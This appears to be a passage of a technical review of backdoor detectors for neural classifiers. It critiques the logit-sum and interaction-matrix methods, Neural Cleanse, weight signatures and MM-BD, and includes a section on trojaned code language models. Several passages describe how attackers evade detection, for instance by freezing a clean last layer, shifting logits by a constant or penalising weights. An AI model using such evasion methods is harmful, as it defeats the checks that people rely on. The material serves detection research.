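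Their CIFAR-10 networks were also fairly weak, with 84% accuracy on clean images. Nguyen and Tran reached 94.15% with a variant of the same network when they introduced WaNet. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) report about 91% for backdoored ResNet-18 networks in *MM-BD*, a paper on another detector. Logits usually keep growing as training continues, so the relationship values of better-trained networks could be quite different.

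### A linear last layer cannot produce interactions

The players in this game are groups of penultimate features, and the reward is a logit. The last layer computes the logit by adding the features' contributions to a bias. Suppose the bias is 1, one half of the features contributes 3 and the other half contributes 2. The logit is 1 when all features are set to zero, 4 with only the first half, 3 with only the second half and 6 with both. The interaction is therefore

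$$6 - 4 - 3 + 1 = 0$$

The same happens with any bias $b$ and any contributions $c_i$ and $c_j$:

$$(b + c_i + c_j) - (b + c_i) - (b + c_j) + b = 0$$

The weights drop out, so the result is zero for every pair of images, every way of splitting the features and every network, clean or backdoored. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, each half is a "dummy player", which adds the same amount to every group and doesn't interact with any other player. Under their definition, every entry in the matrix would be zero.

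The published values range from 32.7 to 212.9, so Xu and colleagues must have calculated something else. Their formula can be read in several ways because $S'$ is undefined. The table shows the results of four of these readings for the example above.

| Reading of the formula | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Each half's value comes from a game without the other half, as in Zhang and colleagues | 5 − 3 − 2 = 0 | Interaction, which is 0 for any linear layer |
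| Both halves' values come from the same two-player game | 5 − (3 + 2) = 0 | Nothing, since the result is 0 for any network |
| As in Zhang and colleagues, but the reward without any features counts as 0 instead of 1 | 6 − 4 − 3 = −1 | The bias, with its sign reversed |
| The sum covers all four halves, and fewer than four are subtracted | Depends on the halves | Contributions |

On the most literal reading, both values come from the same game. The result is then zero even for a non-linear network, because the Shapley values of two players always add up to the total reward, and the pair receives that same total as a single player. If the calculation leaves out the bias in one place, every entry in a row is the same, whichever class supplies the second image. Equal entries contradict the matrix Xu and colleagues show for a clean CIFAR-10 network, where a class cooperates with some classes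 and competes with others.

A different choice of features or output is unlikely to explain the numbers either. ResNet-18 averages each feature map just before the last layer, and averaging is linear too, so features from before that step still do not interact. Features from earlier layers could interact, but Xu and colleagues state that they used the layer before the last. Softmax would also create interactions, but probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the interaction of two halves could not exceed 2.

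The likeliest explanation is that the reported values measure contributions. This is an inference from the arithmetic, as Xu and colleagues do not discuss the problem. If the calculation simply adds up the Shapley values of all four halves, a matrix entry becomes

$$[z_{k_1}(x_1) - b_{k_1}] + [z_{k_1}(x_2) - b_{k_1}]$$

which is the sum of the $k_1$ logits of the two original images, minus the biases. Swapping the halves then has no effect, because a feature contributes the same amount whichever features accompany it. The positive averages for clean networks fit this reading. An image's features normally raise the logit of its own class, so contributions should be positive on average.

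The claim of cross-class cooperation could still hold after this correction. An octagon that raises the speed-limit logit helps the speed-limit class even if it interacts with nothing. But contributions calculated in this way mix help from other classes with the class's own features. Suppose the two halves of the image from $k_1$ contribute 3 and 4 to the $k_1$ logit, and the halves of the image from $k_2$ contribute 2 and −1. The entry is 8, of which 7 comes from the class's own image. A backdoored network that became more confident about ordinary images of the target class would therefore have high values in the target's row, even without help from other classes. A more informative test would compare the target logit in backdoored and clean networks on images of other classes alone, but Xu et al. do not report this comparison.

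Xu et al. also say their analysis uses "information theory techniques", but they compute no entropy or mutual information. They call the method "theoretical-guaranteed" without stating a theorem that bounds the detector's error rate.

### Adding up logits

The matrix requires access to the penultimate features, which someone who uses a classifier through an online service doesn't have. Xu and colleagues therefore propose a version that needs only the logits. The defender collects a few images of every class, runs them through the network and adds up the results:

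$$r = \sum_i \sum_j F(x_{ij})$$

Here $F(x_{ij})$ is the list of logits for image $j$ of class $i$, so $r$ contains one sum per class. If a class's sum exceeds the bound $b$, the method reports a backdoor with that class as the target. Xu and colleagues used ten random images per class, or 100 images each for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 430 for GTSRB.

They add that the images need not be trustworthy and may even contain the trigger. This is plausible, since a triggered image would raise the target's sum further. But the mix of classes matters, because too many stop signs in a collection raise the stop sum in a clean network too.

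Xu and colleagues call the sum a "macroscopic representation" of the interactions but do not derive one from the other. If the matrix contained interactions, there would be no connection, because the logit sum does not subtract the separate effects. The connection is simple if the matrix contains contributions, because a class's row then consists of that class's logits on images from all classes, with its own images counted more often.

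The traffic-sign networks from the first section show what the logit sum can detect. We use one clean photograph per class: the stop sign from before, a speed-limit sign with a value of 3 for numerals, and a warning sign with a value of 3 for the yellow diamond. The target class is "speed limit" in all the backdoored networks. In the cooperating network, we assume the diamond supports "speed limit" with a weight of 0.5, the same as the octagon.

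| Network | Stop sum | Speed-limit sum | Warning sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Backdoor: trigger outweighs the octagon | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Backdoor: octagon and diamond cooperate | −1 | 11 | −1 |
| Backdoor: trigger outweighs the octagon, speed-limit bias raised by 3 | −1 | 11 | −1 |
| No backdoor, all biases raised by 3 | 8 | 11 | 8 |

All five networks classify the three photographs correctly. A backdoor whose trigger only outweighs the octagon leaves the sums unchanged, so the method would miss it. Cooperation between features raises the target class's sum from 2 to 11, but so does a higher bias for that class. A bias applies equally to every image, so no features cooperate in that network. A high logit sum therefore can't confirm the explanation that led Xu and colleagues to use it.

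The clean network in the last row has the same speed-limit sum as two of the backdoored ones. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to all of them changes the sums but not the probabilities or predictions. With a bound of 5, the method would flag this clean network for all three classes. Conversely, an attacker could lower every bias of the cooperating network by 3. The sums would then be −10, 2 and −10, and the network would pass. With the 100 images that Xu and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, adding 1 to every logit changes each sum by 100.

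A defender could avoid this by comparing a network's classes with each other instead of with a fixed bound. Some other detectors are not affected by such a constant. Wang, Xiang and colleagues measure the margin between a class's logit and the next highest, so any shared constant cancels. *Model X-ray* (2024) describes a method that uses only the predicted labels, which also suits services that do not disclose logits. A defender could not calculate the sum of Xu and colleagues even from a service that returns probabilities, because probabilities determine the logits only up to an unknown constant for each image.

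### Detection rates

For the detection test, Xu and colleagues used 100 clean networks for each data set and 100 backdoored networks for each attack on it, 1,200 in all. They set the bound so that their method flagged none of the clean networks, and did the same for Neural Cleanse, the only method they compared it with. The table shows the share of backdoored networks each method found and the time it took to check one network.

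| Data set | Method | BadNets | WaNet | LIRA | Seconds per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logit sum | 98% | 100% | 100% | 0.1 |
| MNIST | Neural Cleanse | 33% | 24% | 21% | 180 |
| CIFAR-10 | Logit sum | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | Neural Cleanse | 25% | 17% | 16% | 240 |
| GTSRB | Logit sum | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.48 |
| GTSRB | Neural Cleanse | 27% | 18% | 15% | 1,800 |

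The logit sum detected 99.8% of the backdoored networks on average, and Neural Cleanse detected 21.8%. The abstract describes this difference of 78 percentage points as "a 78% increase in average in detection accuracy", but the logit sum's detection rate was more than four times that of Neural Cleanse. The abstract also reports an "order-of-magnitude" saving in time, which understates the result, since the logit sum was at least 1,600 times faster.

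These detection rates are for the logit sum. Xu and colleagues give none for the matrix, so how well it separates individual networks is unknown. The logit sum's near-perfect score shows that the target class in these backdoored networks had higher logits on a balanced set of ordinary images than any class in the clean networks. This should not happen if the trigger merely outweighs the other features, leaving them and the biases unchanged.

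Xu and colleagues chose the bound to give a false positive rate of zero on the same clean networks that they tested, so that rate is not a finding. If the bound is the highest score among 100 clean networks, another clean network from the same training recipe has about a 1 in 101 chance of exceeding it, which would still be a good result. However, a defender who downloads a network rarely knows the recipe, and the size of the logits varies with the architecture, the data and the length of training. Xu and colleagues do not say how to choose the bound without a collection of similar clean networks.

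### Neural Cleanse as the comparison

Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, was the first method for detecting backdoored networks and became the usual yardstick. It searches for the trigger. For each class, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, look for the smallest patch that makes the network assign clean images of all other classes to that class. The patch has a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, whose values between 0 and 1 determine how far the pattern replaces each pixel:

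$$x' = (1 - m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

An optimiser adjusts both to minimise the classification error for the class under test plus $\lambda|m|$, where $|m|$ is the total size of the mask. The factor $\lambda$ sets the weight given to mask size, and the procedure adjusts it so that the patch works on more than 99% of the images. If the network has a backdoor, a small patch should be enough for the target class, because the trigger already provides a shortcut.

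The method then checks whether one patch is unusually small. It computes the median patch size over all classes and each patch's distance from that median. A patch's anomaly index is its distance divided by 1.4826 times the median distance. If the median size is 60 pixels and the median distance is 10, a patch of 16 pixels has an index of 44/14.8, or about 3. An index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor. In the method's original tests, all six backdoored networks had an index above 3, and all the matching clean networks were below 2.

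Xu and colleagues detected only a quarter to a third of the BadNets networks with Neural Cleanse, although it was designed for such patches. They allowed no false positives, which probably explains much of the low detection rate. A small patch can sometimes make a clean network predict a particular class, so the threshold had to be above the score of the most extreme of 100 clean networks. Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 with 30 networks of each kind. It detected 96.7% of the BadNets networks whose trigger worked on every other class, but it cleared only 56.7% of the clean networks. With a threshold strict enough to clear all the clean networks, it would have missed many more backdoors.

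The results for MNIST are harder to reconcile. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) used Neural Cleanse to find all 20 backdoored MNIST networks and flagged none of the 20 clean ones. Xu and colleagues found 33% at best. False positives are easier to avoid among 20 clean networks than among 100, and the networks and attacks were not identical, but the difference is large.

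Neural Cleanse was a weak baseline for WaNet and LIRA. It searches for a small patch, but a warp changes the whole image. Nguyen and Tran had already shown that WaNet evades Neural Cleanse. An earlier version of their attack did not, because the network had learned small pixel-level traces of the warping instead of the warp itself, so they added the training on random warps. Xu and colleagues mention these results and chose WaNet and LIRA because both attacks defeat existing defences. The comparison confirms that the logit sum works where a search for patches fails, but it does not test the sum against other methods that do not assume a patch.

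Xu and colleagues also overstate how fast the running time of Neural Cleanse grows. They say it rises with the square of the number of classes because the method attacks every class from every other, but the method runs one search per class, and Wang, Yao and colleagues describe its running time as proportional to the number of classes. A face-recognition network with 1,283 classes took them 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total. In the tests of Xu and colleagues, the time for ResNet-18 rose by a factor of 7.5 between CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, which has 4.3 times as many classes. Quadratic growth would have meant a factor of 18.5. Even with linear growth, Neural Cleanse takes much longer than the logit sum, which runs the images through the network only once.

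If features of other classes raise the target logit, as the cooperation claim holds, a backdoored network should misclassify some borderline clean images as the target. In the Neural Cleanse paper, Wang, Yao and colleagues looked for backdoors by checking whether a network's mistakes on clean images favoured one class, and they report that this consistently failed for their backdoored GTSRB network. Xu and colleagues, however, detected every BadNets network on GTSRB from its logits. Both results can be true if the target logit rises on most images, but rarely by enough to exceed the correct class's logit. The cooperation would then have little effect on predictions unless the trigger is present.

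### Attacks outside the tests

All three attacks in these experiments use dirty labels and a trigger that works on images of any class, the conditions under which the explanation predicts cooperation. A clean-label attack brings little content from other classes into the target class, and a source-specific attack brings in content from only a few. In an all-to-all attack every class is a target, so no single class has to stand out. Yu and colleagues had this problem with their own detector and had to use a different score for clean-label and all-to-all attacks, which compares a network's whole profile with the average profile of clean networks.

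Xu and colleagues also announce a second detector, for individual images. Once the first detector has identified the target class, the second is meant to decide whether an image assigned to that class contains the trigger, based on interactions among the image's own features. They conclude that their method can detect poisoned examples, but they neither explain how to calculate these interactions nor test the detector. If it used penultimate features and a logit, as the matrix does, all the interactions would also be zero.

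Xu et al. make conflicting statements about attackers who know the method. They say that attackers can't manipulate the interactions in a network and describe the method as robust against those who know the defence, but in their conclusion they leave tests against such attackers to future work. The constant in the logits is already a counterexample for the version they tested, and it requires no retraining. A more careful attacker could add a training penalty for high target logits on clean images. This would require no additional access for WaNet and LIRA, which already assume that the attacker controls training.

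### Later tests of related ideas

No one appears to have published an independent replication of the matrix or the logit sum, or compared either with later detectors. *IBD-PSC* (2024) has a similar name but is unrelated. Its "IBD" stands for "input-level backdoor detection", and the method examines individual inputs by scaling the network's parameters.

The lack of a replication matters because detectors often do much worse when other researchers test them. The margin method of Wang, Xiang and colleagues detected between 76.7% and 100% of the backdoored CIFAR-10 networks in their main test, depending on the attack, and flagged 13.3% of the clean ones. When Yu and colleagues ran it on a broader set of attacks and architectures, it detected 31.9% of the backdoored CIFAR-10 networks and flagged 26.0% of the clean ones. Yu and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but they used the official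 code and adjusted every competing method's thresholds to their networks.

Yu and colleagues' own method, HTell, is the later method most similar to the logit sum. It uses no images and instead feeds random numbers to the last part of the network in place of real features. It then averages the resulting probabilities for each class and reports a backdoor if one average is too high. Yu and colleagues set the thresholds on 85 clean and 485 backdoored networks. In tests on other networks, HTell detected 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored ones and identified the right target class, and it wrongly flagged 2.11% of 426 clean ones. The attacks included BadNets, WaNet and LIRA. Yu and colleagues compared HTell with seven other methods, but not with the logit sum.

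These results support part of what Xu and colleagues claimed. The target class tends to respond too strongly to inputs without a trigger, across many architectures and attacks and with thresholds fixed in advance. But random numbers do not represent the features of any class, so the results are compatible with a general bias towards the target class and do not require features such as octagons or diamonds to support that class. *Model X-ray* offers similar evidence from predicted labels. It mixes three clean images in varying proportions and maps the predictions, and in backdoored networks the target class takes up an unusually large part of the map. Because this method ignores logits, their overall level cannot explain the effect.

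HTell's results also suggest how much a fixed threshold depends on the network. Yu and colleagues had to choose the score, the threshold and the distribution of the random numbers separately for each architecture. With uniformly distributed numbers, the detection rate was 99.1% for ResNet-18 but only 62.5% for EfficientNet, which needed normally distributed ones. A single bound on raw logit sums is even less likely to suit different architectures, because these sums, unlike the probabilities HTell uses, are not on a common scale.

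Yu and colleagues then tested HTell against attackers who know the method. In one attack, they trained a clean network, froze its last part and retrained the earlier layers on poisoned data. HTell's detection rate dropped to 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on GTSRB. The attack success rate was about half a percentage point higher than before, and accuracy on clean images fell by less than one point. When they fed the random numbers into the network one block earlier, the detection rate rose back to 92.1% on CIFAR-10 and 89.3% on GTSRB.

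The logit sum might withstand this attack better, because it is computed by passing real images through the whole network, and the retrained layers could still produce features from a clean stop sign that raise the speed-limit logit. But the frozen networks are a problem for Xu et al.'s explanation that poisoned training strengthens the weights connecting all kinds of features to the target class. These networks had the last-layer weights and biases of a clean network, and the backdoor worked just as well.

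## What final-layer weights and output margins show

The frozen networks show that a backdoor can work without any change to the last layer. But most attacks also retrain that layer, and Xu and colleagues expect this to link features of every class to the target class. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) had already derived why this might happen and used the effect to build a detector that needs no images.

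### How poisoned images change the target class's weights

The weights from all the penultimate features to one class form a row of the last layer's weight matrix. Training on an image with penultimate features $h$ changes the row of class $c$ as follows:

$$w_c \leftarrow w_c + \eta\,(y_c - p_c)\,h$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size, $y_c$ is 1 if the image's label is $c$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_c$ is the probability that the network currently gives class $c$. The bracket is positive for images labelled $c$ and negative for all others. Training therefore adds scaled features of images labelled $c$ to row $c$ and subtracts those of all other images.

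Poisoned images come from every class but carry the target label. Fields and colleagues write the features of a triggered image as $h + \Delta$, where $h$ is the features of the same image without the trigger and $\Delta$ is the change the trigger causes. The target class's row of the final-layer weights gains both parts, so it accumulates features from the whole data set, while every other row gains features only from its own class.

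The last step of the argument depends on the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Many networks apply it just before the last layer, so their penultimate features are never negative. Each gain then raises some weights in the target row and lowers none, and Fields and colleagues conclude that this row's average weight should end up higher than that of any other row.

We can work through one update in the traffic-sign example. Suppose all weights start at zero, so each of the three classes has a probability of 1/3, and the learning rate is 0.3. The training image is a stop sign with a sticker, labeled "speed limit". Its feature values are 3 for the octagon, 1 for numerals, 0 for the diamond and 4 for the sticker.

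| Change in the weights for | Octagon | Numerals | Diamond | Sticker | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit (target) | +0.6 | +0.2 | 0 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Stop | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Warning | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

Each column sums to zero because the probabilities and the label values both sum to 1, so the target row can rise only if other rows fall.

A clean stop sign has features 3, 1, 0 and 0 and the label "stop". Training on it from the same starting point lowers the octagon's weight for "speed limit" by 0.3. Two such images cancel the gain from the poisoned one, and a third makes the weight negative. None of them changes the sticker's weight, because the sticker feature is 0 in clean images. Most training sets contain far more than three clean images of a class for each poisoned one, so the target row may well have a raised average even though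 its octagon weight is negative.

In the imaginary networks from the earlier sections, the speed-limit row has an average weight of 0 without a backdoor, 0.5 if the sticker merely outweighs the octagon, and 0.875 if the octagon and the diamond cooperate. A test of row averages could therefore find a backdoor that leaves Xu et al.'s logit sum unchanged, but a positive result would not be evidence of cross-class cooperation.

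### When the target row should not rise

The derivation assumes a trigger that works on images of all classes. With a source-specific trigger, the target row gains features from the source classes only. Triggered images from the remaining classes keep their correct labels, so they lower the trigger's own weights in the target row. In an all-to-all attack every class is a target, so every row gains features from other classes and none stands out.

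Clean-label poisoning removes most of the effect. The poisoned images already belong to the target class, so their ordinary features would have entered the target class's row of final-layer weights anyway. The only new features are those of the trigger and the faint traces of other classes that the label-consistent attack adds.

The source features must also reach the penultimate layer. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) reports that the penultimate features of triggered images cluster near the average for the target class. If so, poisoned images mostly add the target class's own features to its weight row, much as extra clean images of that class would. But this result describes a trained network. Early in training, the penultimate features of triggered images may still include those of the source class, which may already have affected the weights.

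Fields and colleagues report some evidence for this from the TrojanNN attack, in which the attacker designs a trigger to excite chosen neurons in a trained network and then retrains only the layers after them. In two speech-recognition networks, the target row's average rose almost twice as much when the chosen neurons were in a late, fully connected layer as when they were in a convolutional layer. Attacking the late layer leaves most of the feature extraction unchanged, so the source features should survive better. The result fits the derivation, but it comes from only two networks, and the attacks also differ in how many layers they retrain.

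Whether the ReLU assumption holds depends on the architecture. Yu, Yin and colleagues found non-negative features in VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet networks, but both positive and negative features in networks that normalise their features at the end. If a poisoned image has the features 3 and −5, adding them to the target row lowers the row's average.

### Testing for one unusually high row

Fields and colleagues average the weights in each row and sort the averages from lowest to highest, $\bar w_{(1)}$ to $\bar w_{(C)}$, where $C$ is the number of classes. They then use Dixon's Q, a statistic from 1950 for finding a single outlier in a small sample:

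$$Q = \frac{\bar w_{(C)} - \bar w_{(C-1)}}{\bar w_{(C)} - \bar w_{(1)}}$$

Q is the gap between the two highest row averages, divided by the range of all the averages. Suppose a network has eight classes, with row averages of −0.03, −0.02, −0.01, −0.01, 0, 0, 0.01 and 0.06. The gap is 0.05 and the range is 0.09, so Q is 0.56. With eight values, a Q above 0.468 indicates an outlier at 90% confidence, so the test would flag the network and identify the last class as the target. Multiplying all the weights by a constant or adding the same number to each does not change Q. But the test could miss two backdoors with different target classes, since Q would measure the gap between the two raised rows.

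The main test used 174 backdoored and 502 clean networks from the TrojAI programme, covering seven architecture families. The attacks poisoned 2% to 50% of the training data. Some triggers were coloured polygons that covered part of the object, and others were Instagram filters that changed the whole image. The table shows the trade-off at different thresholds.

| Trigger | Threshold for Q | Clean networks flagged | Backdoored networks missed |
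|---|---|---|---|
| Polygon | 0.297 | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| Polygon | 0.38 | 3.8% | 2% |
| Polygon | 0.433 | 1.8% | 4.5% |
| Polygon | 0.492 | 1.0% | 8.0% |
| Filter | not given | 44.6% | 4.7% |
| Filter | not given | 24.3% | 9.3% |
| Filter | not given | 9.0% | 16.3% |
| Filter | not given | 4.0% | 19.7% |

The paper reports inconsistent results for the filters. Its text says that a threshold of 0.3 misses 2% of the backdoored networks and flags 9% of the clean ones, but in its results table the test misses 16.3% at that false positive rate, and still misses 4.7% when it flags almost half of the clean networks. The false positive rate in the text is plausible, because nearly the same threshold flags 8.6% of the clean networks in the polygon test, so the 2% is probably the error. The introduction's figure of 98% detection with under 4% false positives applies only to the polygons, not to the whole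 collection as the introduction claims. Fields and colleagues also chose these thresholds on the networks they tested, so the rates for new networks are likely to be somewhat worse.

If poisoned images raise the weights in the target row, Q should increase with the share of poisoned images. It did, with a correlation of 0.27 for polygons and 0.51 for filters, so the poisoned share accounts for about 7% and 26% of the variation in Q. The relationship is loose, perhaps because architecture and trigger size also varied.

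Dirty-label poisoning enlarges the target class, so the target's row might be unusual because of class size rather than the backdoor. Fields and colleagues tested this on German traffic signs (GTSRB), where class 0 has 210 training images and class 3 has 2,250. The target row stood out whichever of the two was the target, and two clean networks trained on the same unbalanced data had no notable outlier. They infer that the effect does not depend on the distribution of the training data, but four networks are limited evidence for such a broad claim. In a larger test on GTSRB, Q separated 40 backdoored networks from 20 clean ones without error. All of these attacks poisoned at least 10% of the data, far more than the 0.15% that was enough on CIFAR-10.

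A backdoor can raise the target row's average without making it an outlier. In an age-recognition network with a TrojanNN backdoor, the target row's average was higher than in the clean version, and the other rows' averages were lower. But the target row had started out unusually low, so it did not become the highest. A defender would have noticed the change only by comparing the network with its clean version.

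An attacker who controls training can also suppress the signal. Fields and colleagues added a penalty for any gap between the target row's average weight and the overall average. The row no longer stood out, while the attack success rate fell only from 99.1% to 98.3% and clean accuracy from 97.6% to 95.8%. However, the penalty left a new trace by giving many weights in the target row almost the same small negative value.

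### Searching for the largest margin

MM-BD, the detector of Wang, Xiang and colleagues, examines the output of the whole network instead of the weights. For each class $c$, it searches for the image $x$ that maximises the class's lead over the runner-up:

$$r_c = \max_x \Big[z_c(x) - \max_{k \neq c} z_k(x)\Big]$$

The search starts from 30 images of random pixels and adjusts them step by step to increase the lead, keeping the pixel values within the permitted range. The largest lead it finds is the class's maximum margin. The resulting image need not look like a trigger or anything recognizable, and the method needs no clean images.

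To decide whether the largest margin $r_{\max}$ is suspicious, Wang, Xiang and colleagues fit a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the margins of the other classes. If $H_0(r_{\max})$ is the share of this distribution that lies below the largest margin and $K$ is the number of classes, the p-value is

$$p = 1 - H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1}$$

The largest of several values is bound to be fairly high, and the exponent corrects for this. The method reports a backdoor if p is below 0.05. With ten classes, a share of 0.99 gives a p of 0.086, so the method reports no backdoor, while a share of 0.999 gives a p of 0.009, so it reports one.

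Wang, Xiang and colleagues expect a large margin because the trigger is nearly the same in every poisoned image, whereas birds or trucks vary a great deal. The network overfits to the repeated pattern, which boosts the target logit and lowers the others. They also give an argument for a simple linear model, in which a trigger $v$ is added to an image $x$ of source class $s$ and $t$ is the target class. Suppose the model classifies every training image correctly by a margin of at least $\tau$. Then the following hold for the clean and the triggered image:

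$$(w_s - w_t)\cdot x \geq \tau$$
$$(w_t - w_s)\cdot (x + v) \geq \tau$$

Adding the two lines removes $x$ and leaves

$$(w_t - w_s)\cdot v \geq 2\tau$$

The trigger must first cancel the source class's lead and then create one for the target class, so it needs at least twice the usual minimum margin.

This argument does not rely on cross-class cooperation. In the traffic-sign network where the sticker outweighs the octagon, "stop" leads by 6 on the clean sign and "speed limit" leads by 2 on the triggered one, so the sticker must contribute 8. In the cooperating network, the leads are 1.5 and 0.5, so the sticker needs to contribute only 2. The less the octagon supports the target, the larger the trigger's margin must be. If the argument carries over to deep networks, MM-BD should more easily find backdoors that lack cooperation, whereas the logit sum detects only those that raise the target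 logit on ordinary images. However, the argument gives only a lower limit on the target's margin, and other classes may also have margins above $2\tau$.

Varying the number of source classes indirectly tests whether the large margin requires features from many classes. Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with triggers that worked on either one source class or all nine, training 30 networks for each combination. The table shows how often MM-BD detected the backdoor and identified the correct target.

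| Trigger | One source class | Nine source classes |
|---|---|---|
| Faint chessboard pattern | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| One altered pixel | 83.3% | 100% |
| BadNets patch | 90.0% | 100% |
| Single-colour patch | 76.7% | 100% |
| Blended noise patch | 86.7% | 100% |
| Average | 84.7% | 98.0% |

Detection was better with nine source classes but still high with one. Features from many classes may therefore add to the margin, but they are not necessary for it.

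The results for the label-consistent attack support this. As the poisoning rate rose, the attack success rates were 11%, 65%, 88% and 94%, and MM-BD detected one, six, eight and ten out of ten networks. Detection rose with the strength of the backdoor even though the poisoned images came from the target class. Fields and colleagues did not test their row averages on this attack. It would be a good test because their derivation implies a much weaker signal for it.

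MM-BD's p-value cannot be used on an all-to-all attack, because every class is a target and none is left to represent normal margins. The margins were still high, and in ten such attacks a threshold taken from clean networks separated target classes from the classes of clean networks almost perfectly.

### From raised weights to large margins

For penultimate features $h$, the target's lead over another class $k$ is

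$$z_t - z_k = (w_t - w_k)\cdot h + (b_t - b_k)$$

If all the features have the same positive value, the difference between the row averages determines the first term. In a ResNet-18 whose 512 features all equal 1, a row average only 0.01 higher adds 5.12 logits to the lead. The shift that Fields and colleagues look for can therefore produce a large margin.

But the margin can be large without a raised average. An attacker or the training process might raise ten of the 512 weights by 1 and lower the other 502 by 0.02. The average would hardly change, but an input that activates only those ten features, each with a value of 1, would gain 10 logits. The search for the maximum margin can concentrate on the most useful features, whereas the row average counts all of them equally.

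The features themselves can also become larger. Wang, Xiang and colleagues capped the activations in the layers before the last one without changing any weights, choosing caps that preserved most of the accuracy on 20 clean images per class. The attack success rate fell from 99.9% to 1.8% for the BadNets patch with nine source classes, and from 91.3% to 9.0% for the single pixel. Unusually large activations were therefore essential to these backdoors. The chessboard pattern still had a success rate of 99.5% after capping, and its activations were only slightly larger than those of clean images, but MM-BD detected it in 90% of the networks. A large margin can therefore have more than one cause, and the statistic does not distinguish between them.

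An unusually large margin can also occur without a backdoor. Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained a network on clean data with an added reward for a large margin in the "truck" class. Its accuracy was normal at 91.4%, but MM-BD flagged it with a p-value of about $10^{-11}$. An honest developer would have no reason to train a network this way, but MM-BD also gave false alarms on clean networks trained on severely unbalanced data. Sampling the smaller classes more often during training helped prevent these false alarms. Imbalance does not explain why MM-BD detects real backdoors, because a network trained on a poisoned dataset with exactly 4,000 images per class still had a p-value of $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$.

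The p-value is also an unreliable guide to the false positive rate. A threshold of 0.05 should flag 5% of clean networks, but it flagged 11.3% on CIFAR-10, where only nine margins are available to fit the distribution. Lowering the threshold to 0.005 removed the false positives but reduced the detection rate from 91.3% to 82.3%.

### Results on other architectures

Both methods did much worse on a wider range of networks. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested them on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean networks. The row-average test detected 64.1% of the backdoored networks and flagged 11.4% of the clean ones. MM-BD detected 38.7% and flagged 21.4%. Yu, Fang and colleagues were promoting their own detector, but they adjusted the thresholds of both methods to each combination of architecture and data set, which should have improved both methods'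 results.

The overall rates conceal large differences between architectures. The next table shows the results for BadNets attacks with eight different patches.

| Architecture | Row averages, CIFAR-10 | Row averages, GTSRB | MM-BD, CIFAR-10 | MM-BD, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 32 of 32 | 40 of 40 | 2 of 32 | 7 of 40 |
| ResNet-18 | 31 of 32 | 40 of 40 | 8 of 32 | 31 of 40 |
| Six-layer network | 1 of 32 | 34 of 40 | 14 of 32 | 34 of 40 |
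| PreActResNet-18 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 40 | 15 of 32 | 38 of 40 |

The row averages revealed nearly every backdoor in ResNet-18 but none in PreActResNet-18, although the two networks are almost the same size. The ReLU assumption may explain this difference. PreActResNet applies the ReLU at the start of each block instead of the end, so its penultimate features can be negative unless the designer adds another ReLU. The row averages also failed on vision transformers, which usually normalise their final features, producing both positive and negative values. Yu, Fang and colleagues do not test this explanation, and it doesn't explain why the row averages worked on traffic signs but not on CIFAR-10 in the six-layer network.

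Their explanation is that training can meet the attacker's goal in several ways. If the trigger changes the features a lot, training can align the target row with that change and enlarge the row's weights. If the change is small, training can adjust a few weights or raise the target's bias. In a ResNet-18 with the Blend attack, the target row's average was unremarkable, but the target class had the largest bias. This resembles the previous section's imaginary network, which has a raised bias and no cooperating features.

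Their detector therefore combines up to 62 statistics of the last layer's weights and biases. It found 97.2% of the backdoors and flagged 1.0% of the clean networks. They had selected the statistics and thresholds using 864 other backdoored networks, but the detection rate fell by at most about two percentage points when they left half of the attacks out of that selection. The last layer thus usually contains a trace of the backdoor, though often not in the row average. When the attacker froze a clean last layer, this detector also failed, finding only 11.7% of the backdoors on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on GTSRB. Freezing also lowered attack success on CIFAR-10 by 9.4 percentage points, whereas Yu, Yin and colleagues measured a slight gain.

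The target row also differs in length, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Gu, Javidi and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, studied networks trained well beyond reaching zero training error, when the rows of a clean network become almost equal in length. On CIFAR-100, the lengths varied by 0.9% in a clean network, 1.7% with 1% poisoned data and 5.3% with 5% poisoned data. The target row was consistently shorter than the others. A shorter row can still have a higher average weight. For example, a row with the weights 1 and 1 is much shorter than one with 3 and −3 but has a higher average.

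This result is harder to reconcile with those of Yu, Fang and colleagues, who found that a long row was among the best signs of the target class in most architectures. Training time may explain the difference, but neither group compares the two results. Whatever the reason, a defender who expected the target row to be longer would have picked the wrong class in the networks of Gu, Javidi and colleagues.

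MM-BD's performance also varied with architecture in *ArcGen* (2025), a study by another group. For BadNets attacks on ImageNet classifiers, MM-BD's area under the curve (AUC) ranged from 0.47 to 0.94 across eight architectures. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. This comparison, too, comes from the developers of a rival method.

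*On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and Alipour, 2024) tests for the shift in models that decide whether a program is vulnerable or whether two programs are copies. The triggers were harmless extra lines of code or renamed variables. None of the models had shifted weights for the target class, even when fine-tuning changed only the classifier. Hussain and colleagues suggest that the models are so large that the change spreads over many weights, and that the triggers are subtler than image filters. A simpler explanation is that these models are transformers, whose final features usually include both positive and negative values, so the derivation would not predict a shift.

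### What the TrojAI programme found

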